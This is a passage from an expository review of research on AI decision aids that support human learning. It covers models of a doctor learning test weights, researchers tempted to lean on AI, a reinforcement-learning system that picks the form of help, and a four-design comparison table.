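Each test adds a² to the doctor's average squared error if the doctor doesn't use it, because its information is missing, and (a − h)² if the doctor does, because of the mistaken belief. Leaving out test 1 adds 0.09, while using it adds 0.25, because the doctor overrates it. The best choice for a single patient is therefore tests 2 and 3, with an error of 0.0925, although test 1 is the most informative.

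Now suppose that the doctor sees many patients and learns a test's true weight after using it once. The table shows the total error.

| Tests used | After 1 patient | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 2 and 3 | 0.0925 | 0.1825 | 0.2725 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |

Using all three tests is better from the third patient onwards. With only tests 2 and 3, the doctor never learns what test 1 means and keeps losing 0.09 per patient.

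The designer's patience, δ, is the weight given to each decision relative to the one before it. In this example, including test 1 is worthwhile if δ is above 0.64. δ can also be read as the probability that there will be another patient, in which case 0.64 means an average of about 2.8 patients. If the doctor learns slowly, with each use removing only a tenth of the mistaken belief, the threshold rises to about 0.90, or roughly ten patients. Noti and colleagues prove that greater patience and faster learning both favour more informative tests, and that the algorithm can do as well as possible by choosing one set of tests and keeping to it.

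A designer who ignores learning can still get good results in the short run. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* did so with chess help that suited moves to each player's level, but it used positions where the researchers expected a large difference, and it did not measure learning. In Noti and colleagues' model, such help resembles choosing the tests that the doctor already understands, so it may not make players stronger.

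The model assumes that the algorithm knows the true weights, what the doctor believes and how fast the doctor learns. It also assumes that a person who keeps using a piece of information will come to understand it. The experiments on explained recommendations cast doubt on the last assumption, because people often saw useful information and learned little. The case for teaching depends on the doctor making the final prediction, and it holds even though the algorithm is better than the doctor throughout.

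### Temptation and self-control

A designer who wants people to learn also has to consider whether they will choose to learn. Fudenberg and Levine model a junior researcher who is either skilled or unskilled. In each period, the researcher picks a short-term project, which yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, or a long-term project, which yields more in the next period. A skilled researcher always succeeds. An unskilled one succeeds more often with AI than alone, but can become skilled only by working alone.

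Resisting temptation has a cost, which depends on the immediate payoff the researcher gives up:

cost of self-control = α × (best immediate payoff available − immediate payoff of the chosen option)²

Here α measures how hard the researcher finds it to resist the immediate payoff. In an invented example, α is 0.6, an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, and the long-term project's payoff is worth 1.5 today. Without AI, the long-term project is worth 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.50. When AI is available, the best immediate payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so the same project done alone is worth 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.22.

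| What the unskilled researcher does | Value without AI | Value with AI on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term project, alone | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Long-term project, alone | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Short-term project, with AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long-term project, with AI | – | 0.82 |

An impatient researcher has the AI do the long-term project and stays unskilled, which Fudenberg and Levine call "blowing off". If temptation is somewhat stronger (α = 0.8), the researcher gives up the long-term project and has the AI do the short-term one ("discouragement"). A patient researcher still works alone, because a skilled researcher can earn 1 in every later period, but now picks the short-term project, although the long-term one was better before AI arrived ("reversal"). The AI then changes what people do without anyone using it. Reversal depends on the squared term in the formula. If the cost of self-control rose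 in proportion to the payoff given up, the AI would lower the value of both unaided projects equally and their order would not change.

AI can also raise skill in this model. A skilled researcher can get a guaranteed payoff now, which makes it harder to hold out for a later one, so some researchers prefer to stay unskilled when there is no AI. Once AI makes quick payoffs easy for unskilled researchers too, staying unskilled no longer protects them from temptation, and they may decide to learn. This "encouragement" makes them worse off, because AI has only made the alternative to learning worse. Encouragement also requires large delayed rewards. With the success rates in the example, Fudenberg and Levine's condition can hold only if the long-term project's payoff exceeds 3.75.

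Fudenberg and Levine conclude that there is a role for training rules and staged access, in which people build a skill before they get the AI. Two assumptions in their model limit this advice. The first is that using AI teaches the researcher nothing, although people have learned from AI-written letters and contrastive explanations. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that the model does not distinguish between forms of AI and so cannot represent a well-designed tutor. The second is that a skilled researcher does better alone than with AI. Where even experts do better with AI, the model gives no reason to become skilled, and the case for learning has to rest on responsibility, the possibility that the AI will be unavailable, or the value of competence.

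### Choosing the support for each person

A system could choose the form of help for each decision instead of using one design for everybody. Buçinca and colleagues built such a system in their 2024 paper on offline reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. The offline version learns from existing records rather than by experimenting on people.

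The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictitious person. The system described each situation, or state, by five facts:

- whether the user was low or high in need for cognition
- which of four concepts decided the question (intensity, goal, safety or a medical condition)
- whether the AI's recommendation was right
- whether the user had so far answered at least 60% of questions on that concept correctly
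- whether the user had done well on three unaided questions at the start

This makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each one, the system could take one of four actions: give no help, show an explanation alone, show a recommendation with an explanation, or offer both behind a button. The reward was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the user got the current question right, and d is 1 if the user later got an unaided question on the same concept right. With λ = 0 the system cares only about accuracy now, and with λ = 1 only about learning.

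The researchers collected the records by giving 142 people randomly chosen forms of help on 24 questions each. The program kept a score for every combination of state and action and moved it a little towards the reward that followed. In each state, the finished system takes the action with the highest score. When optimised for accuracy, it mostly showed a recommendation with an explanation if the AI was right and withheld help if the AI was wrong. When optimised for learning, it more often gave people low in need for cognition an explanation without a recommendation.

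The researchers then tested the systems on new people in two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. In both, people were more accurate with the accuracy system than when they got an explained recommendation on every question. In the first, those high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, those low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

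These results overstate what a real system could do, because the state included whether the AI was right, which came from the answer key. Buçinca and colleagues call this simplification unrealistic. With only two options, a system that knows its recommendation is wrong also knows the right answer. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) offers more practical evidence from predictions about defendants awaiting trial. Its system decided when to advise based partly on the person's own prediction, and people were more accurate with it than when they always received advice.

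Learning was much harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with the learning system than with the accuracy system (p = 0.02), but no more than with ordinary recommendations with explanations. In the second, learning did not differ significantly among the six systems and fixed designs. The researchers think the second experiment gave people too little practice, with 15 assisted questions instead of 21, and that the explanations gave facts about exercise without showing how to weigh one goal against another.

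There may also have been too little training data. The 142 people made 3,408 assisted decisions, or about 13 for each combination of state and action. The reward for learning came from one unaided answer for every four assisted questions, so there were only 852 such answers. The system also had only four forms of help to choose from, and none of them reliably taught people.

### Four designs compared

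The table compares four ways of giving help. "Untested" marks an outcome on which the main experiments on that design made no comparison.

| Design | Time cost | Accuracy with the aid | Learning | User acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained recommendation | Untested | 0.58 on exercises, against 0.31 without AI | No significant gain over no AI on exercises, or over correctness feedback on meals | Less sense of choice than with a contrast |
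| Explanation only | Untested | No apparent loss on meals, where the AI was always right; some people accepted more wrong advice on exercises | Clear gain on meals; on exercises, better than an explained recommendation only for people low in need for cognition | No significant difference in trust or enjoyment |
| Contrastive explanation | Untested | 0.56 on exercises, not significantly below 0.58 | 0.47 afterwards, against 0.39 with an explained recommendation | More sense of choice, no significant difference in enjoyment |
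| Rationed help | Untested | Lower than with free access at first, then level | 64% improvement at chess, against 30% with free access | Untested directly; players with free access finished 24% fewer games |

The rows come from different tasks, so the numbers in one row cannot be compared with those in another. Rationed help also has a different baseline, which is free access to help. INSEAD Knowledge notes that the two versions of the chess program differed only slightly.

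Most employers would ask first about the empty column. The nearest evidence comes from the exercise experiment, where ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly between the groups, but people can spend longer on a task without finding it more demanding. Buçinca and colleagues warn that delays and extra steps that are acceptable in a classroom may not be acceptable at work. A contrastive explanation avoids that problem better than the designs that withhold the answer, because the user can still act on the recommendation at once.

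A bank that lends every day and holds its officers responsible for their decisions could reasonably start with contrastive explanations. It could limit how much help trainees get, since they need the practice most and a senior officer checks their work anyway. For a form that each officer fills in once a year, a plain recommendation would probably be enough.
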